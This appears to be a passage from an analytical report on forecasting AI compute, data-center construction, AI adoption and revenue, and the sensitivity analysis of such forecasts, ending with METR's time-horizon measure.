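Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, argued that the time it takes to build things will slow growth even if nothing runs out. In their view, investors are unlikely to spend a trillion dollars at once on something with uncertain returns, and will instead spend perhaps ten times as much as before, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide whether to continue. Each step takes longer than the last because larger projects have longer lead times.

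| What the developer must do | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

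The lead time rises by four to five years between $30 million and $300 billion, a span of four tenfold increases. Edelman and Ho rounded this to one extra year per tenfold increase. They estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion of compute and that this stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but they expected longer lead times to delay it to about 2035.

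The rule gives 2035 only if the delays accumulate, as Edelman and Ho noted briefly under their chart. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 tenfold steps, and takes 5.3 years at 2.2-fold a year. Starting in mid-2025, that leads to late 2030, and adding a single delay of 1.8 years gives 2032. Suppose instead that each year's worth of growth is delayed by the extra lead time that applies at that scale. The extra delay rises steadily from zero to 1.8 years, so it averages 0.9 years and adds up to 4.9 years over 5.3 years' worth of growth. The trillion-dollar cluster then arrives in late 2035, by which time growth has slowed from 2.2-fold to about 1.3-fold a year.

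The forecast depends on whether each expansion has to wait for the one before it. If investors insist on seeing returns from one expansion before they fund the next, the delays accumulate. If companies order the next site while builders are still working on the last one, a longer lead time mostly delays the schedule only once, and 2032 is the better estimate. In 2026, companies appear to be closer to the second pattern. Meta has already committed to buildings it will start renting in 2028 and 2029, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, both faster than the 2.2-fold in the original calculation. This could still change if lenders become more cautious.

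The size of the effect is also uncertain. Edelman and Ho's rule added a full year to lead times for each tenfold increase, but near the end of their article they wrote that lead times might rise by only 4 months "instead of 8 months". With accumulating delays, 8 months gives 2034 and 4 months gives 2032.

They also listed reasons why the slowdown might be smaller. Better benchmarks could let investors judge a model's value before customers have used it. xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, though such projects normally take about two years, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money. A government could spend heavily to save time, or robots could speed up construction. The argument also applies to a developer's whole stock of compute rather than to its largest training run, so developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold for another year or two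 by giving training a larger share of the stock.

### Announced, delayed and imaginary data centers

Announced projects add up to more than developers will build, but analysts disagree about how much more. The research firm Bernstein estimated that 35% to 40% of announced capacity worldwide was at risk of delay or cancellation, according to Asianet Newsable. Bernstein blamed the supply of power more than a lack of money. In Northern Virginia, Frankfurt and London, new sites were waiting three to four years for a grid connection, and suppliers were quoting delivery times of 80 to 100 weeks for large transformers and switchgear. Bernstein expected cancellations to increase into 2027 and the backlog to clear after that.

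In April 2026, a stronger claim spread that half of the US data centers due that year would open late or never. The figures came from Sightline Climate, which counted about 12 gigawatts due in 2026 and only 5 under construction. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, replied in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. They argued that Sightline had mostly tracked large public announcements, many from developers without customers, financing or equipment orders. SemiAnalysis had never expected those projects to open in 2026. Over six months, it had changed its end-of-2026 forecast by about 1% for the big cloud companies' own sites and by less than 5% for rented sites.

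SemiAnalysis's argument about the denominator is sound, although the company sells these forecasts and so has a reason to criticize cheaper ones. A stable forecast is also not necessarily accurate. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe real delays in detail. A developer in New Jersey planned to finish the first 50 megawatts of a campus for the cloud company Nebius in four months and needed ten or eleven. Oracle told investors to expect a New Mexico campus in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis moved its own estimate to 2029 after regulators demanded a full review of the campus's gas pipeline.

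Rystad Energy's forecast supports both positions, that most announced capacity won't arrive on time and that most projects well under way will arrive with moderate delays. Developers have announced 300 gigawatts of US capacity for 2027 to 2030, and Rystad expects 121, or 40%. It expects slow construction to push nearly a third of its forecast capacity for 2027 and 2028 past the planned year. Careful trackers still disagree on the total. Rystad's figures imply 72 gigawatts of US additions in 2027 and 2028. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, expected 96, a third more, with 34 in the top 20 states in 2027 and 62 nationwide in 2028, though the two sources may count capacity differently.

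Requests for grid connections are an even worse guide than announcements. By August 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had requests for 474 gigawatts, about five times the state's record demand, and about 90% of the projects were data centers. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that in September ERCOT conditionally put 66 gigawatts in its top tier and 128 in a second one, and excluded 302 from its first group study. Many requests are duplicates. McKinsey found that developers apply in several places to see which will supply power first, and that some want only to sell the connection rights to a richer company, according to ITPro's *Analysts ponder whether big tech is 'overbuilding' as AI infrastructure projects accelerate*.

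A forecaster can use these lists by assigning each stage its own completion rate. A site with land, power, permits and equipment on order might get 90%, and one with only a request to the grid operator might get 10%. If developers withdraw 100 gigawatts of such requests, the forecast falls by 10 gigawatts.

### Permission to build and permission to train

Permission to connect and run data centers can change quickly, as it did in Texas in 2026. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking grid connections, and the grid operator ERCOT stopped approving the start-up of those using 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September, Abbott also halted their environmental permits. The state began issuing permits again in mid-November, but National Law Review found no sign by 28 November that ERCOT had resumed grid approvals. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas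 Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that the grid pause may not apply to sites that generate all their own power or to those in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's territory.

Abbott lost his office in the November midterm elections to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a new pause on permits. Voters in ten states also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and went against data centers in all but one, Trapnell (2026) reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. The morning after the elections, senior leaders at OpenAI discussed whether to lower expectations for the company's 2027 capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America’s AI Boom*.

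Analysts' estimates of how much data center capacity could be delayed or lost differ widely. Wilden's *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (2026) reports that the energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 gigawatts of planned capacity faced new risk. The Standard's *Trump's midterm drubbing demonstrates the power of data center opponents* reports that Goldman Sachs thought temporary halts might affect 45% of planned US expansion but would not last long. Compute Forecast's *US Midterms 2026, Part 1* (2026) estimated that 46 to 70 gigawatts could slip beyond 2030 or never be built. Rystad Energy expected a new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 to delay about 3 gigawatts.

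These figures mostly measure different things. Orennia and Goldman Sachs counted the capacity that new rules might affect, and Compute Forecast counted what could go wrong. Rystad estimated the delay from one pause, after removing projects it never expected to go ahead. Only 16% of the planned capacity it expects to be built still needs approval. Even if the pauses last another year, Rystad expects 170 gigawatts at the end of 2029 instead of 177. The 7-gigawatt difference is less than three months of construction at Rystad's average rate of 30 gigawatts a year.

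Rystad thinks the cost of reserving grid capacity will matter for longer. From January, Virginia will require new data centers to commit for 14 years and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. That is up to $1.5 billion for a one-gigawatt site, compared with about $17 billion for the chips at Epoch's 2024 prices. A large cloud company can afford the collateral, but a speculator hoping to resell a grid connection probably can't.

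AI developers can also pause their own training because of safety concerns. If a developer's training compute grows fivefold a year, a two-week pause leaves it about 6% below its previous path, and a six-month pause leaves it about 55% below. The chips stay installed, so the compute stock is unaffected unless the developer also cuts its chip orders. The developer can use the chips to serve customers during the pause and may catch up quickly afterwards. A forecast of training compute therefore needs an assumption about voluntary pauses, but a forecast of chip sales can usually ignore short ones.

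Forecasters can't extrapolate pauses the way they extrapolate chip sales, because pauses have no growth rate and a few months of Texas politics are too short a record to show how often they happen or how long they last. But ignoring pauses amounts to assuming they have no chance of happening. A forecaster can instead estimate the average delay by multiplying the chance of a pause by its length and the share of capacity it would affect. An even chance of a one-year pause that affects 16% of capacity gives an average delay of about one month. The effect on 2027 is smaller still, because about three-quarters of the capacity that Barkin and colleagues counted for that year is already under construction. They found that most of the 2028 capacity had not been started, so it is much more exposed.

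An average also hides the risk that pauses spread. If the five largest US markets (Texas, Virginia, Pennsylvania, Ohio and Georgia) each had an independent 30% chance of halting new projects, the chance of all five doing so would be about 0.2%. If the same public anger drove the decision in every state, the chance would be close to 30%. The votes of November 2026 went the same way in nearly every place that held one, so the chance is probably well above 0.2%. A forecast for 2029 or 2030 should therefore include at least one scenario in which several large states halt new projects at the same time.

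## Forecasting deployment

Developers who get permits and power will keep building only if customers pay for what the new capacity produces. A forecast of compute beyond the next few years therefore depends on a forecast of use. Use is hard to forecast, partly because published measures of it have grown anywhere from 1.5-fold to twelvefold a year.

### Users, firms, tokens and revenue

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic στοχεύει σχεδόν να τριπλασιάσει τα ετήσια έσοδά της το 2026*, a Greek version of a Reuters report. OpenAI had announced 100 million in November 2023, so the number roughly tripled each year. At that rate, it would pass the world's population by the end of 2027.

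For American businesses, the main source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks firms every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. The share that used it to produce goods or services rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. That November the Bureau began asking about use in "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes the jump to firms that used AI in areas the old question missed, such as marketing and finance. On the new question, the share rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to the table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

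| Measure | Period | Growth factor per year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT weekly users | Nov 2023 to Oct 2025 | 3.0 | People who use it at least once a week |
| US firms using AI, old question | Early 2024 to Sep 2025 | 1.6 | Firms that use AI to produce goods or services |
| US firms using AI, new question | Nov 2025 to Oct 2026 | 1.5 | Firms that use AI for any purpose |
| Tokens processed | Year to spring 2026 | about 10 | Text that models of any size read and write |
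| OpenAI's run rate | Aug 2025 to Aug 2026 | 3.1 | Customers' payments, less cloud platforms' share |
| Anthropic's run rate | Oct 2025 to Oct 2026 | about 12 | Customers' full payments |

Joining the two Census series would make adoption appear to have multiplied by about 2.5 in little more than a year, although neither series alone shows growth nearly that fast. The series now has another break. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI" in October 2026, following an executive order. The first two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new term doesn't seem to have confused many respondents.

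Willison was updating a September 2025 chart by the asset manager Apollo that appeared to show AI use among large companies falling from around 14% to 12%. On the new question, use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from around 30% in February 2026 to about 41% in October. The earlier fall was a poor predictor of use over the following year.

The token figure comes from Epoch AI, which found roughly tenfold annual growth both in Google's own count and in the research firm Exponential View's estimate for all providers. The revenue figures are not quite comparable. You and Bye (2026) explain in *An update on AI's most important number* that when customers buy through a cloud platform, OpenAI counts only its own share of the payment as revenue, while Anthropic counts the whole payment.

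These measures grow at different rates because revenue is the number of customers multiplied by the tokens each one uses and the price per token. Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September 2026 was about 13 times that of the year before, and its net revenue retention was about 900%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. On the usual definition, that means customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much. Those customers would then account for about two thirds of the revenue growth, which a count of users or firms would not capture.

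### S-curves and their ceilings

Counts of users or firms can't grow exponentially for ever, so forecasters usually fit them with an S-shaped curve. The simplest is the logistic:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))).

N is the number of adopters at time t, and K is the number who will eventually adopt. The rate r sets how fast adoption grows while it is still rare, and t₀ is the date when N reaches half of K. N grows at the proportional rate r(1 − N/K), so growth is nearly exponential at first and falls toward zero as N approaches K.

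Frank Bass, a marketing researcher, published a more detailed model in 1969. In it, the number of new adopters per year is

(p + qN/K) × (K − N).

The last factor is the number of people who have yet to adopt. Each year a fraction p of them adopt on their own initiative. The coefficient q measures imitation, which grows stronger as more people adopt. If p is zero, the model becomes the logistic. Adoption is fastest ln(q/p)/(p + q) years after launch. In 1990 Sultan, Farley and Lehmann averaged the results of 213 applications and got 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. With those values, adoption is fastest a little over six years after launch.

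Early data contain very little information about the ceiling, K, because K hardly affects the curve while N/K is small. This is a serious problem in the Census series. For a logistic curve, ln(N/(K − N)) is a straight line in time, so one can assume a value for K and fit the other parameters by ordinary regression. The table gives the results for the 24 surveys that used the November 2025 wording.

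| Assumed ceiling, share of firms | Typical error of fit | Forecast for end of 2027 | Forecast for end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.50 points | 32% | 39% |
| 60% | 0.47 points | 35% | 54% |
| 100% | 0.45 points | 37% | 72% |

The surveys do not show whether AI use will level off at two in five firms or reach all of them. The curve with the highest ceiling fits best, but only by 0.05 percentage points, which is small given that the reported share once fell by 1.4 points between consecutive surveys. All three curves are also too low for the last four surveys, because adoption sped up over the summer and a logistic curve's percentage growth can only decline.

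The ceiling therefore has to come from judgement or from comparable technologies, and the choice of comparison largely determines the answer. Almost every firm eventually adopted email, but only a small minority adopted industrial robots. For the next six months, a forecaster can use firms' own plans instead of a ceiling. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and adoption at the end of June was in line with that, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Over 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and the share in late June was 21.7%.

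The ceiling may also move. You and Bye suggest that AI revenue may follow a series of stacked S-curves, each beginning when models become good enough for a new kind of work. OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022 and reached a run rate of $1 billion in 2023 after launching ChatGPT, then its growth slowed to threefold in 2024. Coding agents seem to have started another curve in late 2025. A forecaster who fitted one S-curve to chatbot revenue would have set the ceiling too low, and nobody knows how many more curves there will be.

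### Extrapolating revenue

Forecasters of AI revenue have little history to work from. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, based its short-term trend on OpenAI's revenue, which was $1 billion in 2023 and about $4 billion in 2024, and expected growth to slow gradually. When a defender of the scenario wrote that AI companies triple their revenue every year, a critic objected that the claim seemed to rest on two data points from one company. The defender conceded that there were only about two years of data but said that each year had several figures.

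The critics were right that a forecast based on a single yearly change is unreliable. In the random-walk model, such a forecast has an error variance of σ²(τ + τ²) when made τ years ahead. If σ is 0.4, a two-year forecast is typically wrong by a factor of 2.7. But this uncertainty was no reason to expect slower growth rather than faster, and growth sped up. According to You and Bye's figures, the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026, it grew at an annual rate of 7.5-fold.

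Anthropic's own targets were also far too low. In October 2025 the company was aiming for a run rate of $20 billion in 2026, or $26 billion in the best case, Liberal.gr reported. The run rate reached $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. Early in 2026 Epoch AI found that Anthropic's run rate had grown tenfold a year since passing $1 billion, but only sevenfold a year since July 2025, and warned that extrapolating such rates was aggressive. Starting from $9 billion at the end of 2025, growth at those rates would have produced $61 billion and $46 billion by the end of October 2026, so even the higher projection was a quarter too low.

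Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed since the spring. Quarterly revenue was about $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, so it multiplied by 2.4 and then by 1.5. The company told investors that growth would fall below its historical pace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic files for Nasdaq listing and says revenue growth will slow* (2026), but no one knows how far it will fall. The run rate rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October, which is consistent with growth of either 14% a month or $10 billion a month. A year later, the run rate would be about $390 billion at the first pace and $201 billion at the second.

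Revenue growing threefold a year would match the size of the world economy in about six years, according to a calculation by You and Bye. Like Carey's limit on training budgets, this gives only the latest date by which the trend must end.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 gave forecasters detailed accounts for a leading AI developer.

| | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
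|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Compute cost per dollar of revenue | $0.55 | $0.58 |
| Operating loss | $0.69 billion | $0.57 billion |

(The net loss for the nine months was about $104 billion, but most of it came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which have little to do with the cost of running the company's models.)

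The commitments matter more for a forecast. Anthropic has promised to pay $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030, Asianet Newsable reported. Its customers have promised much less. According to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026), usage-based sales, which customers can cut at any time, supplied 80% of revenue in the first half of the year, while some of the infrastructure contracts require Anthropic to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. One equipment lease alone will cost about $125 billion over five years.

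Half of the commitments, spread evenly from October 2026 to the end of 2030, comes to about $106 billion a year. If compute keeps costing 58 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic needs average revenue of about $180 billion a year to support those payments. Revenue growth of roughly 40% a year from October's run rate would be enough. The company has always grown much faster than that, so the commitments are less reckless than the headline figure suggests. But if revenue stopped growing at $81 billion, the payments would exceed all of the company's revenue. The listing and a private share sale raised $107 billion, enough to cover about one year of payments.

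### Will demand outgrow capacity?

Epoch AI's estimate of a coming compute shortage, published in May 2026, compares the tokens the world's chips could produce with the tokens people might want. For supply, Epoch modelled a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6. Each request contains 8,000 tokens of input and asks for 1,000 tokens of output. The arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond per request for the input and 0.5 milliseconds for the output. For every token of output, however, the chips must also read the whole 500-gigabyte model from memory, along with each request's stored context. Reading the model takes 0.87 milliseconds, whether the rack is serving one request or hundreds. A batch of B requests therefore needs

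1.5B milliseconds of arithmetic and 869 + 0.5B milliseconds of memory traffic.

The two can overlap, so the slower one determines the rack's speed. They take equal time at a batch of 869 requests, where the rack produces about 670,000 tokens a second, and larger batches don't increase output. Real racks are less efficient, and Epoch lowered its estimate to about 400,000 tokens a second after calibrating the model against 111 benchmark runs. Together, 27,000 such racks and 21,000 of the newer GB300 racks could produce 20 billion tokens a second. Longer contexts require more memory and arithmetic, so capacity falls to 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input and to 500 million with 128,000. Epoch expects all three capacity figures to grow 3.4-fold a year.

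Epoch estimated how many tokens programmers would demand if all those who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. About 47% of the world's 30 million software engineers, or 14 million, used AI every day in mid-2025. By Epoch's estimate, Meta's employees averaged about a million output tokens a day each. Some Apple engineers may spend $300 a day, enough for 25 million tokens from Kimi K2.6. At those rates, 14 million engineers would use between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Epoch inferred growth of about tenfold a year from the token counts.

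If demand grows tenfold a year and supply grows 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply grows about 2.9-fold a year. This rate can be used to calculate when a shortage would begin.

| Input per request | Supply, tokens per second | Shortage if demand is 200 million | Shortage if demand is 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | after 4.3 years | after 1.5 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | after 3.2 years | after 5 months |
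| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | after 10 months | already |

The last row supports Epoch's conclusion that a shortage was likely soon, but the first row does not. The supply figure covers only the GB200 and GB300, which make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. This omission is roughly offset by the assumption that these chips only serve users, when serving takes only about a third of leading developers' computing power.

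A projected shortage may not occur, because rising prices reduce use. The *price elasticity* is the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 1, prices would have to rise 2.9-fold to close one year's gap, compared with 1.7-fold for an elasticity of 2 and almost ninefold for 0.5. Epoch expects the largest models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones.

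Better software could also narrow the gap. If it doubled each chip's token output every year, supply would grow 6.8-fold a year and demand would outgrow it by a factor of only 1.5. But cheaper tokens attract more use. With a price elasticity of 1.5, halving the price multiplies use by 2.8, so customers would need 1.4 times as many chips even though each token needed half as much hardware. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes costs plummeting while usage rises fast enough to keep total spending climbing.

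Sellers can also ration use without changing the price, as Anthropic has done by reducing its quotas at peak hours. The requests this prevents don't appear in any statistics.

Observed use is the smaller of what customers want at the current price and what sellers can supply. If demand keeps growing tenfold a year but chips run short, growth in measured use will slow to 3.4-fold a year, and a forecaster who treats use as demand will wrongly conclude that interest in AI has faded. Epoch acknowledges that its own proxies err in the other direction, because API prices fell considerably during the period and part of the tenfold growth was a response to lower prices.

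Prices help show whether supply or demand is limiting use. When use slows, rising prices and waiting times suggest a supply shortage, while discounts suggest weak demand. Oracle's 20% premium on renewed contracts suggests that supply was still short in November 2026. Anthropic's third quarter is harder to interpret. Franzen reported that the company has in the past wanted more computing power than cloud providers would sell it. Yet its revenue per dollar of compute fell from $1.82 in the first half of the year to $1.71 in the third quarter, which would be unexpected if a chip shortage were the only limit on sales. More spending on training could also explain the fall.

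### How revenue and compute drive each other

Revenue pays for compute, and compute lets a developer train better models and serve them more cheaply. Better and cheaper models attract more use, which brings in more revenue:

revenue → compute → better models, lower prices → more use → revenue.

Let v be the revenue a developer earns per dollar of compute, and c the share of revenue that goes to everything else, such as salaries and marketing. If the developer spends all it has left on compute in the next period, its compute spending is multiplied by

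v(1 − c).

In Anthropic's third quarter, v was 1.71 and c was about 0.45, which gives 0.94. By this measure, revenue could not quite have sustained existing compute spending, let alone the fourfold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates. Cash flow was better, partly because Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares. Operating cash flow in the first half was $3.9 billion, enough to raise compute spending by 44%. Investors and lenders must have supplied most of the rest.

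Small changes in v have large effects. If better models raised it to 2.5, with other costs at the same share of revenue, compute spending could grow by nearly 40% each period without outside money. If a price war lowered v by 20%, spending would have to fall by a quarter, and the developer would have less compute to improve its next model. Contracts that require payment for unused capacity make such a reversal worse.

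Chip orders can fall while revenue is still rising. If a developer keeps its compute stock proportional to its revenue, it buys new chips in proportion to the *increase* in revenue. When the monthly increase drops from $10 billion to $5 billion, chip orders halve. Lenders also respond to revenue growth. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI expects that developers can finance much larger projects, provided their revenue keeps rising.

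Suppliers guarantee some of the financing for AI chips and data centers, which makes chip sales harder to interpret. Investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which makes the chips, guaranteed $30 billion of it. The main guaranteed portion pays 5.75% interest, while the portion without a guarantee pays 8.5%, partly because its lenders are repaid last. Google similarly backs the rent on data centers that another company leases for Anthropic's use. Epoch concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The $4.5 billion that investors committed without a guarantee supports this, but most of the debt depended on Broadcom's guarantee.

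Direct investment obscures demand even more. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a customer that spends it on the chipmaker's products, sales rise by $10 billion even though no outside money has entered the industry. The newsletter Newcomer reported in November that Hunterbrook, a short seller that profits when AMD's shares fall, had accused AMD of financing its customers on a large scale. AMD said the reports misrepresented its business. Nvidia and its venture arm have made a record 121 investments in 2026, and the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, intends to slow the pace.

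Where companies disclose enough, forecasters can correct for this by separating sales to customers the chipmaker has funded or guaranteed from other sales. They can also compare chip purchases with what end users pay for AI, which You and Bye, citing Exponential View, put at nearly $200 billion a year. If Nvidia does cut back its investments, chip orders could fall in 2027 without any change in how much people use AI.

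## Testing which assumptions matter

A forecast that combines spending, chip prices, power and demand can depend on a dozen uncertain numbers, and few forecasters have time to research them all equally well. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the forecast changes when the assumptions change. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain the forecast is as a whole. Forecasters can use sensitivity analysis to decide which inputs deserve more research and which they can fix at any reasonable value.

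### A worked example

In this model, invented for illustration, compute for the largest training run grows each year by the product of the growth factors for spending, FLOP per dollar, and the share of computing power used for training. The forecaster has a central estimate of each factor's average over the next four years, and the table gives the standard deviation of each estimate on a logarithmic scale.

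| Driver | Standard deviation of annual log growth | One-standard-deviation error after four years | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 0.25 | factor of 2.7 | 79% |
| FLOP per dollar | 0.08 | factor of 1.4 | 8% |
| Share used for training | 0.10 | factor of 1.5 | 13% |
| All three, if independent | 0.28 | factor of 3.1 | 100% |

The simplest test changes one input and holds the others at their central values. If spending grows one standard deviation (0.25 in log terms) faster per year than expected for four years, the natural logarithm of compute ends up 4 × 0.25 = 1 above the forecast, so compute is e¹, or about 2.7, times the forecast.

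To change all three at once, we add their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) and get 0.0625 + 0.0064 + 0.0100 = 0.0789. The combined standard deviation is therefore 0.28 a year, and the typical error after four years is a factor of 3.1. Spending accounts for 79% of the variance. Knowing future FLOP per dollar exactly would reduce the typical error only from a factor of 3.1 to 2.9, while knowing future spending exactly would reduce it to 1.7.

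These figures assume that a wrong growth rate stays wrong for all four years. If each year's error were independent of the last, the errors would partly cancel and the typical error would be a factor of 1.8.

The results also depend on the ranges the forecaster chose. *sensobol* (2021), a guide to software for this kind of analysis, notes that an input's influence depends on its assumed probability distribution as well as on the model's equations. If the standard deviation for FLOP per dollar were 0.16 instead of 0.08, that input's share of the variance would rise from 8% to 26%. Performance per dollar has recently grown by 6% to 91% a year, so 0.08 would be far too small for a single year, though it may be reasonable for a four-year average.

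### Correlated drivers

Spending and FLOP per dollar are unlikely to be independent, because higher chip prices can increase spending while reducing FLOP per dollar. Suppose the two growth rates have a correlation of −0.5. The variance of their sum then includes an extra term,

2 × (−0.5) × 0.25 × 0.08 = −0.02,

which cuts the total variance from 0.0789 to 0.0589, or by about a quarter. The typical four-year error falls from a factor of 3.1 to 2.6. With a correlation of +0.5, perhaps because better chips encourage companies to spend more, it would be 3.5.

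Correlation also makes the variance shares harder to interpret. With a correlation of −0.5, news that FLOP per dollar is improving faster than expected should *lower* the forecast of compute, because in this model it implies that spending is growing more slowly. That makes sense if the news is a price cut but not if it is a better chip design. One solution is to treat spending and FLOP per dollar as a single group, which here accounts for 83% of the variance. Another is to model chip prices separately, so that the correlation no longer has to capture their effect.

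### Interactions

One-at-a-time tests rank the drivers correctly in the first version of this model because the drivers are independent and their logarithms add. The tests can fail badly when the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

Suppose a forecaster doesn't know whether a developer has enough power for 10 or 20 units of compute, or whether it has enough chips for 10 or 20. The scarcer resource sets the limit. Starting from 10 for each, doubling only the power leaves compute at 10, and so does doubling only the chips. A forecaster who tested the two assumptions separately would conclude that neither matters, but doubling both doubles the compute.

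One-at-a-time tests miss more of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli and colleagues represent the combinations of ten inputs as a ten-dimensional cube. Changing one input at a time from the centre never leaves the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere fills less than 0.25% of the volume, so the tests leave the rest unexplored. This does no harm if the model is linear, but of the 280 highly cited papers they reviewed, fewer than one in ten had a clearly linear model, while about a third relied on one-at-a-time tests.

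They suggest that modellers still use the practice because it is easy to interpret, because they trust their central case, and because changing many inputs at once makes a model more likely to crash. A full test may also produce an embarrassingly wide range of results, and modellers are then tempted to narrow the input ranges until the output looks useful.

### Sobol indices

The standard way to measure interactions is with Sobol indices, which divide up the variance of the model's output. Write Y for the output and X for one input. The *first-order index* is

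S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y).

E[Y | X] is the average output for a given value of X, with all other inputs varying. The index measures how much of the variance would disappear, on average, if one learned the true value of X. The *total index* also counts the interactions that involve X:

T = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X)] / Var(Y).

It measures how much variance would remain, on average, if one knew everything except X.

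In the example of power and chips, compute is 20 units with a probability of one quarter and 10 otherwise, so its variance is 18.75. When power is 10, compute is always 10, and when power is 20, compute averages 15. Those two averages have a variance of 6.25, so S = 6.25/18.75, or one third. The total index uses the variance that remains once the number of chips is known. If there are chips for only 10 units, compute is 10 whatever the power, so the variance is 0. If there are chips for 20, compute is 10 or 20 depending on power, so the variance is 25. The average of these two variances is 12.5, so T = 12.5/18.75, or two thirds. T is larger than S because it includes the interaction between power and chips.

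When inputs are independent, an input's first-order and total indices are equal only if its effect simply adds to that of the others, according to *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024). A modeller can safely hold an input constant if its total index is small, but not if only its first-order index is small, because the input may still matter in combination with others.

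For complicated models, analysts estimate the indices by simulation. They run the model with random inputs, then run it again with the same value of X and new random values for everything else. Over many pairs of runs, the correlation between the first and second outputs estimates the first-order index. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses this design on a model of whether AI could improve its own software in an accelerating loop, drawing six uncertain inputs at random and measuring how much each contributes to the variation in outcomes.

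Analysts can also calculate the indices for each future date, as *The Role of Bifurcations in Parameter Estimation* (2026) does for a model of vegetation. Suppose the invented compute model also had an uncertain starting level, with a standard deviation of 0.15 on the logarithmic scale. That uncertainty would account for 22% of the variance after one year but less than 2% after four, because errors in the growth rates build up over time. Better counts of existing chips would therefore improve short-term forecasts the most.

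### METR's time horizon

Sobol indices show which numbers matter within a given set of equations, but the equations may be wrong. Uncertainty about the equations is often larger than uncertainty about the numbers, as it is in forecasts of AI capability. Many of these forecasts use the *time horizon*, a measure developed by the research organization METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that an AI model completes successfully half the time.

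METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from one second to more than 20 hours. It runs each AI model on each task several times and fits the curve

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and k controls how quickly success declines on longer tasks. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/k). If k is 0.6, it is a tenth of the 50% horizon.

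METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested how much the horizons depend on choices in this analysis.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| A different selection of tasks | Often a factor of two either way |
| Another curve for the success rate | Down by up to 35% for recent models |
| Private tasks only | Down 40% for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for other models |
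| Correcting for noise in task lengths | Down about 30% for leading models, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible |

One test shows how the form of the curve can distort a result. METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved on the model's real performance, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing the model's few failures on very easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it predicted less success on very long tasks.

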